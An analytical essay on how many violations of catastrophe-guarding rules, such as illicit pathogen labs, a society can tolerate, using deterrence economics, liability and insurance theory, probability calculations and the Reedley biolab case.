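# How much rule-breaking can be tolerated when a violation might cause a catastrophe

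## The question and the three ways violations cause harm

Governments rarely try to stop every offence because enforcement is costly, as the economist George Stigler (1974) explained in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. A harder question is whether a government can reason the same way about rules that guard against catastrophe, where almost every violation is harmless but one might kill millions of people.

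A city is sensible to tolerate some shoplifting. Shops hire guards and raise prices a little to cover the loss, and the police spend their time on worse crimes. It is far from clear that the world should also tolerate a few laboratories working illegally on pathogens that could start a pandemic, even though the argument for doing so looks the same. Finding every such laboratory would be enormously expensive, and most of them would never hurt anyone.

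A recent Californian case comes close to the second example, though the facts are less clear than the headlines suggested. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a farm town of about 25,000 people, followed a foul smell and a garden hose into a supposedly vacant warehouse. She found droppings from 1,000 laboratory mice, a refrigerator labelled "Ebola" and vials marked "Malaria" and "HIV", according to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention determined that at least 20 potentially infectious agents were present, but nobody tested the vials. In May 2026 a federal jury convicted the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, of wire fraud over imported COVID-19 tests and of making false statements to the Food and Drug Administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted*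 (2026). Prosecutors had not charged him with running an illicit biolab, and his lawyer denied that he ran one.

Here, a violation is an act that breaks a rule meant to prevent harm, whether or not harm follows. Violating a cooperative agreement, such as a treaty, is usually called defection. The violation rate can mean either the number of violations per year or the share of regulated actors who violate. If one laboratory breaks a rule fifty times a year, the annual count is the same as if fifty laboratories each break it once, but there are far fewer violators. The calculations below use violations per year.

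### Three questions inside "tolerance"

To say that a society tolerates some violations can mean at least three things, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The planning question is what violation rate an enforcer should allow for. The answer is the tolerated rate, which is the rate an enforcer leaves in place because removing it would cost too much. It depends partly on the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers a given violation (and discovers it in time, where that matters). It also depends on how many actors are undeterrable, meaning that no threatened penalty would stop them. False alarms, which are accusations or interventions against people who have not broken a rule and were not about to, also count against stricter enforcement. Stigler includes the punishment of innocent people among the costs of enforcement.

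The survival question is what rate of violations a regime can withstand. For a pathogen, the answer depends on how it spreads and how well hospitals cope, not on budgets. The survivable rate of shoplifting is so far above the tolerated rate that nobody needs to calculate it, but for pandemic pathogens the survivable rate might be lower than any affordable inspectorate could achieve. A tolerated rate can then be the best that the budget will buy and still be too high to survive. In that case the remedy has to come from outside the budget, for instance from restricting who can get the materials.

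The response question asks what to do about a known violation that did no harm. Expecting some violations does not justify ignoring a known one, though people easily confuse the two. A tax office that budgets for some evasion still pursues the evaders it finds. The question is hard to answer for Reedley. A near miss is a violation or failure that could have caused a catastrophe but did not. The warehouse may have been one if the vials held live pathogens, but if they held inert test stock, it was a fraud involving alarmingly labelled vials. Without tests, nobody can say which response would have been proportionate. Officials moved slowly in any case. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported that the court delayed sentencing again in late October 2026. KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today*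 (2026) reported that state health officials planned to remove the last materials in November, almost four years after the discovery, once a court had cleared their destruction.

### Cumulative, threshold and single-violation harm

How much a violation matters depends on how harm builds up.

Cumulative harm grows with the number of violations. Each adds the same small amount, h, so n violations do n × h of harm. Shoplifting is an everyday example. The closest example on a catastrophic scale is greenhouse-gas emissions above an agreed limit, where no single emitter matters much. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper on technologies that could devastate civilisation by default, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gives a separate category to cases where a great many actors each do slight damage and the total is ruinous.

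Threshold harm stays small until total violations pass a certain level, then becomes catastrophic. Anglers who exceed the catch limit on a lake do no lasting damage while enough fish remain to breed, but the stock collapses once too few are left. Bostrom imagines a catastrophic version in which greenhouse gases build up for years with little visible effect before temperatures shoot up.

In single-violation harm, one violation can cause the whole catastrophe. Most campfires lit during a fire ban burn out, but one can burn down the forest. Bostrom's extreme case is a biological agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions if released at a single point. These losses have a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the average.

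The practical difference is how much warning an enforcer gets. Shop owners can watch their losses climb and ask for more police. With threshold harm, an enforcer who knows the threshold can safely allow violations up to some margin below it. If the enforcer doesn't know the threshold, each further violation might cross it, and the problem starts to resemble single-violation harm. With single-violation harm, the enforcer may see no losses at all until the catastrophe happens.

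The same technology can fall under different structures depending on what counts as the catastrophe, so one has to define the catastrophe before sorting violations into kinds. Bostrom also imagines a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One violation would be enough to destroy a given city, but the harm to civilisation would be cumulative, since hundreds of people would each have to destroy a city to bring it down.

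Research on global catastrophic risk has tended to focus on cases where a single violation is enough to cause harm. In *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, Natalie Jones (2023) describes a long focus on accidents and malice by individuals or small groups. She argues that researchers should also study catastrophes for which no one person is responsible, and the institutions that shape what people have reason to do. When harm requires many violators, ordinary motives such as money and convenience must be driving them, so enforcement can lower the violation rate by changing those incentives. The same approach is less reliable if one violator is enough, because a change that persuades nearly everybody may still fail to stop the person who causes the catastrophe.

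Jones also draws on a classification in Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Alongside accidents and malice, it separates "commons" risks, where people know that an activity does global damage and carry on, from "latent" risks, where they do not know. Burning fossil fuels was a latent risk before scientists understood warming and is a commons risk now. Latent risks limit the whole discussion because there is no rule to break while a risk is latent, so a violation rate of zero would not show that the activity was safe.

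### The chance of at least one catastrophe

For single-violation harm, a short formula connects the number of violations to the risk. Let p be the chance that one violation causes the catastrophe. That violation passes safely with probability 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, n violations all pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n

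Suppose 1,000 violations happen every year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of a catastrophe in any one year is about 1%. Over a century, there would be 100,000 violations, and the risk would be about 63%.

| Violations per year | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
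| 10 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Cutting violations by 90% therefore lowers the century's risk of a pandemic to about 9.5%, which is a very large improvement but still too high a risk. Lowering it to 1% requires a 99% cut.

Stigler used the same expression for the chance of catching a repeat offender. If police detect one offence with probability p, someone who commits n offences faces at least one conviction with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches certainty as n grows. If p is instead the chance that one violation causes a disaster, enough violations make at least one disaster nearly certain. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the idea to civilisations that thousands or millions of people could end using biotechnology. If E people each have an annual probability P of doing so, civilisation survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(E × y).

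Both versions assume that outcomes are independent and that the probability p is the same for every actor and every year, and neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. For example, if p doubled every decade as techniques improved, 1,000 violations a year would bring the cumulative risk to about 50% within thirty years, compared with 26% if p stayed constant.

Uncertainty about p can lower the long-run risk while making enforcement less effective. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a class of illegal experiments cannot start a pandemic at all, and a 10% chance that each experiment carries a 1 in 10,000 risk. The average is still 1 in 100,000, and the risk in the first year is still about 1%. Over a century, however, the risk is about 10% instead of 63%, because there is a 90% chance that all 100,000 violations are harmless. Cutting violations by 90% lowers the century's risk only from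 10% to about 6%. Bostrom argues similarly that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, since nobody knows whether causing it with a new technology would take one such person or many thousands.

(Variation between violators works in the opposite direction. If some are more dangerous than others and the average stays the same, survival is a little less likely than the formula gives.)

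Correlation between violations matters for the same reason. Suppose p is still 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 violations. If their outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them cause the catastrophe or none does, the century's risk is only 1 in 100,000. If the outcomes are mutually exclusive, so that at most one violation can cause it, the risk is n × p, or 100%. Real violations presumably fall somewhere between, and laboratories that share a strain or a faulty protocol will tend to succeed or fail together. Such correlation lowers the risk here, but it can raise the risk when harm has a threshold, because a burst of violations can push the total past a level that the average rate would never reach.

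Estimating p from experience also takes a long time. It would take about 300,000 harmless violations in a row, or 300 years at 1,000 a year, to conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000. A single harmless violation is therefore almost no evidence that violations of its kind are safe, which is a reason not to base the response to a violation on its outcome.

### Two meanings of "rare"

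When people call a catastrophe from rule-breaking rare, they may mean that few violations happen, that each violation is unlikely to cause harm, or both. The annual risk is about 1% if there are a thousand violations a year that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, ten with a 1 in 1,000 chance, or one with a 1 in 100 chance. An inspector would see routine, nearly always harmless rule-breaking that people have got used to in the first case, but could see an almost spotless compliance record for the year in the last.

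Enforcement mainly reduces n, the number of violations. Penalties deter some violators. Advance regulation, meaning rules such as licences, inspections and bans on possession that are enforced before any harm occurs, stops others before they start. The chance that a given violation ends in catastrophe, p, depends much more on the pathogen and on what happens after something goes wrong than on enforcement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish preventing a catastrophe from responding before it reaches a global scale. Vaccines and fast outbreak detection are forms of response, and they can lower p even if n never changes. In the formula, a tenfold cut in p has the same effect as a tenfold cut in n.

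The number of violations and the average chance that each causes a catastrophe are not fully separate, because enforcement changes which violations remain. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 annual violations are minor shortcuts with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each, while the other ten each carry a chance of about 1 in 1,100. The average is still about 1 in 100,000. A campaign that ended all 990 shortcuts would cut violations by 99% but the annual risk by only about 10%, so an agency that reported only the violation rate would appear to have nearly solved the problem.

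Enforcement can also push an activity somewhere more dangerous. Before Reedley, Zhu's company operated in Fresno, where a customer's lawsuit led to a court-ordered inspection in 2022 that found an unsanitary warehouse. Prosecutors allege that he then moved the business to Reedley and changed the company's name to escape scrutiny. If they are right, the inspection drove the operation into a building that was supposed to be empty.

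## Ordinary crime deterrence and where it breaks down

Economists have a standard way to work out how many violations an enforcer should allow for, and it begins with the person deciding whether to break the rule. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated crime much like a risky choice of job. People offend if they expect to do better that way than by spending their time on something else. For someone indifferent to risk, this comes down to one comparison. If g is the gain from a violation, d is the detection probability and f is the penalty, the person violates when

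g > d × f

The ordinary account of deterrence assumes that detection always leads to punishment. Stigler gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a 1 in 10 chance of conviction, which makes the expected penalty $100. Someone who would gain $150 breaks the rule, and someone who would gain $50 does not.

The enforcer then has to decide how much to spend on deterrence. Becker added up the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them, and looked for the detection probability and penalty that minimise the total. Fines add almost nothing to the total because they only transfer money, whereas prison costs the taxpayer as well as the prisoner. Becker acknowledged that his question sounds strange when restated as how many offences society should permit. The answer is usually more than zero. In Stigler's version, the enforcer keeps spending until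 the last dollar averts only a dollar of harm, which is as much good as it would do elsewhere.

### A worked example

Suppose that an agency spending E million dollars a year leaves 10,000/E violations, so that doubling the budget halves the number. Each violation does $10,000 of harm, or $0.01 million. The total cost to society, in millions of dollars, is

E + 0.01 × 10,000/E = E + 100/E

The lowest total of spending and harm is $20 million, which the agency reaches by spending $10 million and leaving 1,000 violations. Spending either $5 million or $20 million gives a total of $25 million. Halving the remaining 1,000 violations would cost another $10 million and avert only $5 million of harm.

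Now suppose the expected harm from each violation is 10,000 times larger, at $100 million. This is the expected harm from a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The best budget rises to $1 billion, and ten violations remain.

| Expected harm per violation | Best annual budget | Violations left per year | Expected harm left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10 million | 1,000 | $10 million |
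| $1 million | $100 million | 100 | $100 million |
| $100 million | $1 billion | 10 | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 1 | $10 billion |

If h is the expected harm per violation in millions of dollars, the best budget is √(10,000 × h) and the tolerated rate is √(10,000 / h). The tolerated rate falls with the square root of harm, so making violations 10,000 times worse cuts the rate only a hundredfold. Society spends far more on safety, but the expected harm it tolerates also rises, from $10 million to $1 billion a year. At ten violations a year, the risk over a century is still the 1% calculated earlier.

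No finite budget ends every violation in this example, so the tolerated rate never reaches zero unless the expected harm is unbounded, and whether it can be is disputed. Some rules may be easier to enforce completely. Imagine that 1,000 violations happen without any enforcement and that each million dollars prevents ten of them, so that $100 million prevents them all. Each violation then costs $100,000 to prevent. The agency should prevent all 1,000 if each does more than $100,000 of harm, and spend nothing if each does less. A material that only two factories in the world can make might fit this pattern, since inspectors could stay in both.

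The square-root relationship also assumes that doubling the budget halves violations. If halving them took four times the budget, the tolerated rate would vary inversely with the cube root of harm. After the 10,000-fold increase in harm, the same 1,000 violations would then fall to about 46 instead of ten. Nobody has measured how spending affects violations that might cause a catastrophe, so the example illustrates the reasoning but cannot supply a target.

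Becker's theory also supports some tolerance because it counts the benefits offenders get from their offences. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, explain why an enforcer who counts those benefits should stop short of ideal deterrence. If the expected fine equals the harm, the people it only just deters would have gained about as much from offending as others would have lost. Letting a few of them offend does almost no net harm and saves money on detection. Stigler doubted that society places any value on what a murderer or arsonist gains. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, accept that leaving out such gains would justify more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence.

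This dispute matters less for catastrophic risks, because few violators could gain close to $100 million and counting their gains would hardly change the total. The worked example leaves those gains out and still ends with ten violations, only because enforcement is expensive.

Stigler expected governments to enforce the law almost completely against crimes of enormous importance. He cited the tenacious pursuit of the great English train robbers and of Martin Luther King's assassin as evidence that few sane offenders could escape if the police spent enough. But both pursuits began after the crime, which would be too late to prevent a pandemic.

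### Violators who cannot pay, do not care or will not be around

A fine can take no more than the violator owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that people who could cause more harm than they can pay for take too little care. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million. Suppose that a sound tank would cost $400,000 and that the owner has $2 million. Replacing the tank is worthwhile for society. But if the owner pays only after a spill, a 10% chance of losing everything costs him $200,000 on average, which is less than the price of a sound tank, so he keeps the old one.

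The gap between expected liability and expected harm becomes very large for catastrophes. A laboratory with $10 million in assets and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic faces an expected liability of $100, because it cannot pay more than it owns. An operator who cared only about money would spend no more than $100 to prevent an expected loss of $100 million.

Large companies can be in the same position. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, note that the damages from the Deepwater Horizon spill would have bankrupted almost any company other than BP. They also quote the chairman of the Tokyo Electric Power Company after the Fukushima nuclear accident: "No matter how much money we have, it will not be enough."

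Punishing the dangerous act before any spill makes the problem smaller. An inspector who finds the bad tank can impose a fine the owner is able to pay. To deter him, the expected fine only has to exceed the $400,000 he saves, not the harm he risks. But even if the fine takes all of his $2 million, the probability of detection must be above 20%. Limited wealth therefore sets a minimum detection probability that no change in the written penalty can lower.

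Prison can add to the penalty when an offender can't pay a larger fine. Polinsky and Shavell recommend using fines first, since they are cheaper, and then adding prison. They also see a particular use for prison inside firms, where an employer can do little worse to a careless employee than dismiss him. But a life sentence is also a maximum, so prison lowers the minimum probability of detection needed for deterrence without eliminating it.

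In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize earlier writers for treating "judgment proof" injurers, who cannot pay for the harm they cause, the same as "disappearing" defendants, who cannot be found. The two problems need different remedies, because a government can require a licensed laboratory to hold more assets or buy insurance, but neither requirement affects an operator nobody knows about.

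Undeterrable actors may want the catastrophe, expect to die in it, or believe too firmly in what they are doing to care about prison. Suppose that, in the worked example, they commit five violations a year on top of the others, and the agency's spending works only through deterrence. The best budget is still $1 billion, because extra spending has no effect on those five. But 15 violations now remain instead of ten, which raises the risk by half. The agency can reduce the five only by physically stopping people, either by finding them early or by keeping the materials out of their reach.

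Deterrence also requires a living violator and functioning courts, and a catastrophe may eliminate either. A penalty that depends on the harm is therefore weakest when the harm is greatest. Penalizing the act itself again avoids this problem, provided that the authorities discover the act in time.

### Learning from very few cases

Becker could use estimates from state data of how offenders responded to enforcement for seven common felonies. A police chief can hire more officers, see whether burglaries fall and judge whether the money was well spent. An enforcer may have no such feedback when a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

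Agencies struggle to judge how much enforcement is enough, even when they have plenty of cases. Stigler ridiculed the Federal Trade Commission's report on its policing of fur and textile labels in the financial year 1966. The agency had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases at a cost of about $1.3 million plus overheads, but it had no criterion for deciding whether this was too much or too little. An inspectorate for dangerous pathogens could report similar figures and know even less about what its inspections had achieved.

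Past losses are also a poor guide because they usually understate the risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that when losses have a fat tail, actual losses fall below expected losses most of the time. An agency that bases its budget on past losses will usually spend too little, and cuts to its budget will usually appear justified.

The simple model also assumes that the detection probability stays at the level the enforcer chooses. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) starts from the fact that an agency can't hire and train investigators quickly. In its model, an authority gets imperfect signals about what two people are doing and has the staff to investigate only one of them. Suppose that the penalty is $1 million and that each person would gain $600,000 from a serious crime. If only one offends, the authority might pick the right person 80% of the time, making the expected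 penalty $800,000, so neither wants to offend first. If both offend, each has a 50% chance of being investigated. The expected penalty falls to $500,000, which is less than the gain, so both keep offending.

The same budget and penalty can therefore lead to either no crime or a crime wave. Planning around a tolerated rate of violations is safe only if a modest rise wouldn't overwhelm the inspectors. An agency built to handle ten illegal laboratories a year may be unable to respond well to forty, even if each is no more dangerous than before.

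### Why heavier penalties cannot replace detection

Since only d × f matters to a risk-neutral offender, it seems a government can save money by raising fines and cutting detection. Polinsky and Shavell describe a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection. Raising the fine to $10,000 and cutting detection to 10% leaves the expected fine at $1,000, so deterrence stays the same while enforcement costs less. The argument implies that the government should set the largest possible penalty and employ very few inspectors. Becker observed that English-speaking countries combined harsh punishments with little chance of capture in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and he suspected that pressure to keep police budgets low was part of the reason.

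When a single violation can cause the harm, the two policies are not equivalent even if they deter the same people, because detection can stop a violation before it causes harm and a larger fine cannot. Suppose that 100 illegal projects begin under each policy and that any project detected is shut down in time. At 25% detection, 75 projects continue, and at 10% detection, 90 do. The cheaper, low-detection policy therefore carries 20% more risk, even though the expected fine is the same. Ordinary deterrence theory can ignore this difference when the harm happens at the same moment as the crime, as in a theft, but an illegal laboratory may operate for years before anything goes wrong.

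Very heavy penalties also reduce marginal deterrence, the incentive for someone who has already decided to break the law to choose a less harmful crime. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose his hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. If running an unlicensed laboratory carried the same sentence as releasing a pathogen, an operator who feared discovery would have no legal reason not to release one.

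However, Polinsky and Shavell explain that making graded penalties steep enough may require setting the penalties for lesser crimes too low to deter them. Bond and Hagerty find that some grading is always worthwhile during a crime wave, because it draws people away from the worst acts, but that the maximum penalty for every offence can work better when crime is low. In the catastrophic case, much depends on whether the lesser act is itself dangerous. A light penalty for late paperwork seems sensible, but a light penalty for keeping a pandemic pathogen in a garage might tempt more people to do so, and any one of them could cause the disaster.

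An enforcer can avoid part of this conflict by looking harder for the worst offences. Polinsky and Shavell suggest assigning more police to catch kidnappers who kill their victims than those who do not. That is possible only if investigators can tell the crimes apart beforehand. When a single inspection would uncover anything from a missing form to an illegal experiment, inspections have to be frequent enough to deter the most dangerous violation, so fines for minor ones can stay low.

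Mistaken verdicts are another reason for caution. If investigators clear 10% of the guilty people they investigate and condemn 10% of the innocent ones, the penalty loses 20% of its deterrent effect. Half of the loss comes from guilty people going free. The other half comes from punishing innocent people, which makes obeying the law less effective as a way to avoid the penalty. Raising the fine can restore the deterrent, but it also increases the fines imposed on innocent people. Becker noted that judges and juries may respond to severe penalties by refusing to convict, which lowers the chance of punishment when the policy relies most on the penalty.

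Evidence from ordinary crime also favours detection. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believed that certainty of punishment mattered more than severity, and state data on seven felonies usually supported this view. A 10% rise in either generally went with a fall in offences of less than 10%. These were correlations from the 1960s, and causation could partly run the other way, since a surge in crime lowers the share of crimes that police can solve, as in Bond and Hagerty's model. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of a much larger body of research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, also found far more consistent support for certainty than for severity. However, almost all of the support for certainty concerned the chance of being caught.

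This pattern has two explanations. Becker inferred that offenders like risk and so prefer a small chance of a large penalty to a large chance of a small one. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the first years in prison may hurt more than later ones because of stigma and brutality, and that people discount distant years. If so, doubling a sentence produces much less than twice the deterrence. The second explanation seems more likely to apply to a laboratory director, since any conviction would end the director's career. Neither explanation has direct evidence from people who handle catastrophic materials.

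### Acting before the harm

These failures are all reasons to regulate in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared regulation with liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, using four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those parties could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Those responsible for a catastrophe may be unable to pay for it or may escape a lawsuit, and both possibilities count against relying on liability. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints.

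Regulators often know less than the people they regulate, so they may ban a safe method and permit a dangerous one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also warn that governments tend to aim rules at past problems. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, grants that imperfect information stops regulation from achieving the right level of risk, but shows that liability also fails when injurers escape suit or cannot pay in full. He recommends using both. The combination suits a chemical plant, where the owner can pay for most accidents and knows things that the inspector doesn't. It is weaker for a pandemic, because liability may be worth only the $100 calculated above, which leaves prevention mostly to a regulator who may not know enough to set the right rules.

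Safety standards have another gap, because a firm that meets them usually pays nothing for the remaining risk. Polinsky and Shavell therefore expect too much of the risky activity to take place. A hundred laboratories that all follow the rules could pose ten times the risk of ten such laboratories, even though the violation rate is zero in both cases. Licences can limit the number of laboratories directly. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would also hold firms liable for accidents even when they had fully complied with the standards.

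Making possession or preparation a crime can let authorities intervene early. Suppose a laboratory needs five years between acquiring a pathogen and its first dangerous experiment, and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it each year. If possession is a crime, they have a 41% chance of shutting it down before the experiment. If only the experiment is a crime, they may have no grounds to act even if they find the laboratory in its first year.

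Some lawyers regard punishing people for creating risk as a misuse of criminal law, which they think should punish harm. Cuéllar, in *The Institutional Logic of Preventive Crime*, replies that criminal law has long dealt with risk, including by punishing acts that people commit before completing a crime. He describes a 1996 case in which the owner of a fertiliser plant in Soda Springs, Idaho, ordered workers to clean out a tank he had used for cyanide and phosphoric acid. They had no safety equipment, and nobody had tested whether the tank was safe to enter. One worker, Scott Dominguez, almost died. Sending him in would have been just as reckless if the air had turned out to be harmless.

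Cuéllar also argues that criminal investigators tend to be more independent than ordinary regulators and better at uncovering what people hide. Making an activity a crime can also strengthen regulation. For example, once money laundering was a federal offence in the United States, supporters of new financial reporting rules could present them as crime prevention. He acknowledges that criminal enforcement also brings wrongful convictions, unequal policing and the burden of mass imprisonment.

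The most serious problem with possession offences is that the same object can have both innocent and dangerous uses. A freezer of unlabelled samples might belong to a terrorist or to a careless graduate student. Legislators can reduce the problem by limiting the offence to materials with few legitimate uses and requiring a licence for them. The court then has to decide only whether someone knowingly held the material without a licence, not what they would have done with it. This works better for a short list of known pathogens than for general equipment that thousands of laboratories own.

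### Making firms pay for risk

Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose another remedy, two-tier liability, for oil companies that drill in deep water. Federal law at the time capped damages at $75 million unless the firm had been grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would abolish the cap and make one company strictly liable for each well, so that it pays for the damage whether or not it was careless. Before drilling, the company would have to prove that it could pay for a spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, perhaps $20 billion. It would also pay a tax equal to the expected harm to others beyond what it could pay.

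For example, if a well had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $120 billion in damage, a company able to pay $20 billion would leave $100 billion uncovered. The tax would be $10 million a year. If the company made the well ten times safer, the tax would fall to $1 million, so the company would have a reason to prevent even disasters too large for it to pay for.

The tax's weakness is that someone has to estimate the probability of an event that may never have happened. Viscusi and Zeckhauser themselves conclude from the oil spill and Fukushima that it is extremely difficult to predict the nature or size of a catastrophe. A defender of the tax can answer that having no tax also implies an estimate, that the uncovered harm is zero, and that even a rough charge is better. This is a persuasive reason to charge something, but it doesn't settle whether the firm should pay $10 million or $1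 billion. The tax must also fall when a firm becomes safer, or it will discourage drilling without encouraging care.

Under compulsory insurance, a company with its own money at stake estimates the risk. An insurer can inspect a plant, charge more for poor safety or refuse cover. According to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005), compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how much care their customers take. When they cannot, it weakens incentives, because customers pay the same premium however careful they are and no longer fear the loss. Such requirements can also keep people with few assets out of activities that would have been worthwhile.

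Critics have found insurers who underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) accepts these examples but argues that the result depends on how the market works. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, with a specialist insurer that the covered firms might own jointly. Such an insurer would not need to cut prices to compete, and it could pay for safety research that benefits all its members but that no single firm would want to fund alone.

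Yet an insurer can go bankrupt too. One with $50 billion would treat a $10 trillion pandemic as a $50 billion loss. At a 1 in 100,000 annual chance, that would justify a premium of about $500,000 a year before costs, while the expected harm would be $100 million a year. Insurance means that the damages that can be paid are limited by the insurer's wealth instead of the firm's, which helps a lot with an oil spill but only a little with a disaster that would ruin everybody.

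The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has explored making firms whose AI causes a small accident also pay for the risk of a larger one. If a firm causes a modest accident that could foreseeably have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the firm took. For a 10% chance of killing thousands of people, the firm would pay 10% of the damages for killing them. It would pay after the smaller accident, while the firm, the victims and the court all still exist.

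Viscusi and Zeckhauser reject punitive damages for oil spills because, they argue, everyone notices a catastrophic spill, so there is no need to raise damages to make up for undetected ones. This reasoning does not conflict with Weil's, because Weil's extra damages make up for catastrophes after which nobody could collect.

Near-miss damages can easily exceed what a firm can pay. Suppose a laboratory imposes $100 million of expected catastrophic harm each year and has a smaller accident about once in 20 years. A court would have to award $2 billion per accident to charge it for the whole risk, and a laboratory with $10 million would go bankrupt. Near-miss damages therefore need to be backed by compulsory insurance or large asset requirements. They would also give firms a strong reason to hide small accidents, which are the events a regulator most needs to hear about. Lowering the damages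 for firms that report promptly would help, but it would also charge those firms for less of the risk.

### Who sets the probabilities

A government must estimate the probability of a catastrophe to set a tax, an insurer to set a premium, and a court to set damages for a near miss. If the estimate is ten times too low, the payment will be too. The people affected will also have strong reasons to distort the estimate. Firms will lobby the tax office, insurers will cut premiums to compete for customers, and each side in a lawsuit will hire experts whose figures support its case. Someone might even deliberately suffer a small injury to claim damages for a catastrophic risk that didn't exist.

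Courts already estimate uncertain futures when they compensate injured people for lost future earnings, but they can draw on records of thousands of similar careers. For a near miss at a laboratory, two honest experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe might differ by a factor of a hundred. An independent panel could publish a schedule of probabilities before any accident, when no firm or victim would know who would benefit. This would make the figures fairer and more predictable, but not more accurate.

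Enforcing a ban or licence requires a less precise risk estimate than setting a tax. If an experiment might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, the correct tax is $100 million if the chance is 1 in 100,000 but only $1 million if it is 1 in 10 million, so the government must know which estimate is right. To enforce a ban, it only has to make the expected penalty larger than the violator's gain. If the gain is $300,000 and a court can take at most $2 million, a detection probability above 15% is enough under either estimate. Uncertainty about the risk still matters when the government decides what to ban, because an experiment with a 1 in 10 million risk might also lead to a vaccine.

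## Whether expected harm is a sound guide to rare catastrophes

All the tolerated rates calculated above depend on expected harm, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who put the same rule in terms of benefits. He said that someone who cannot predict the effects of an act should choose whatever has the greatest expected benefit.

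Some critics doubt that anyone can correctly estimate the probability of a catastrophe and the loss it would cause. Others think multiplying the two is a mistake even when both are known. A government can answer the first objection with better estimates, but it would need a different rule to answer the second.

### What a quiet record can prove

Suppose that no laboratory has started a pandemic in 50 years. The earlier formula gives a chance of (1 − p)^n for n quiet years in a row, where p is now the annual risk. The highest risk that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

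(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If no catastrophe has occurred in n years, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual risk is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Fifty years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, at that confidence level, only annual risks above about 6%. A risk of 1% a year would produce such a record about 61% of the time, and a risk of 0.1% would do so about 95% of the time, so the record is only weak evidence for the lower risk over the higher one.

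The 6% figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. The 50-year record would look the same if laboratories could never start a pandemic. With a loss of $10 trillion, the expected harm could be anywhere from zero to $600 billion a year, so officials can cite the same record to argue for either more or less spending.

Even a very long record may be misleading about the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a flaw that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found in an argument for the safety of particle colliders. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody can observe a history in which the Earth was destroyed. Observers would see a record of survival whether the risk was low or they had just been lucky. This problem doesn't affect the record of pandemics that leave survivors.

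### Losses larger than any on record

A record can also mislead about the size of losses. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, illustrate the problem with weight and wealth. Weight has a thin tail because no person weighs as much as ten average adults, so one more person barely changes a crowd's average weight. But one billionaire can own more than everyone else in the crowd combined, which gives wealth a fat tail.

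Imagine accidents in which each tenfold increase in deaths is ten times rarer.

| Deaths in one accident | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The true average is 700 deaths a year, of which accidents that kill more than 10,000 people account for 500. But about 95% of 50-year periods would include no such accident, and a statistician who averaged the deaths over one of those periods would most likely get about 100 a year.

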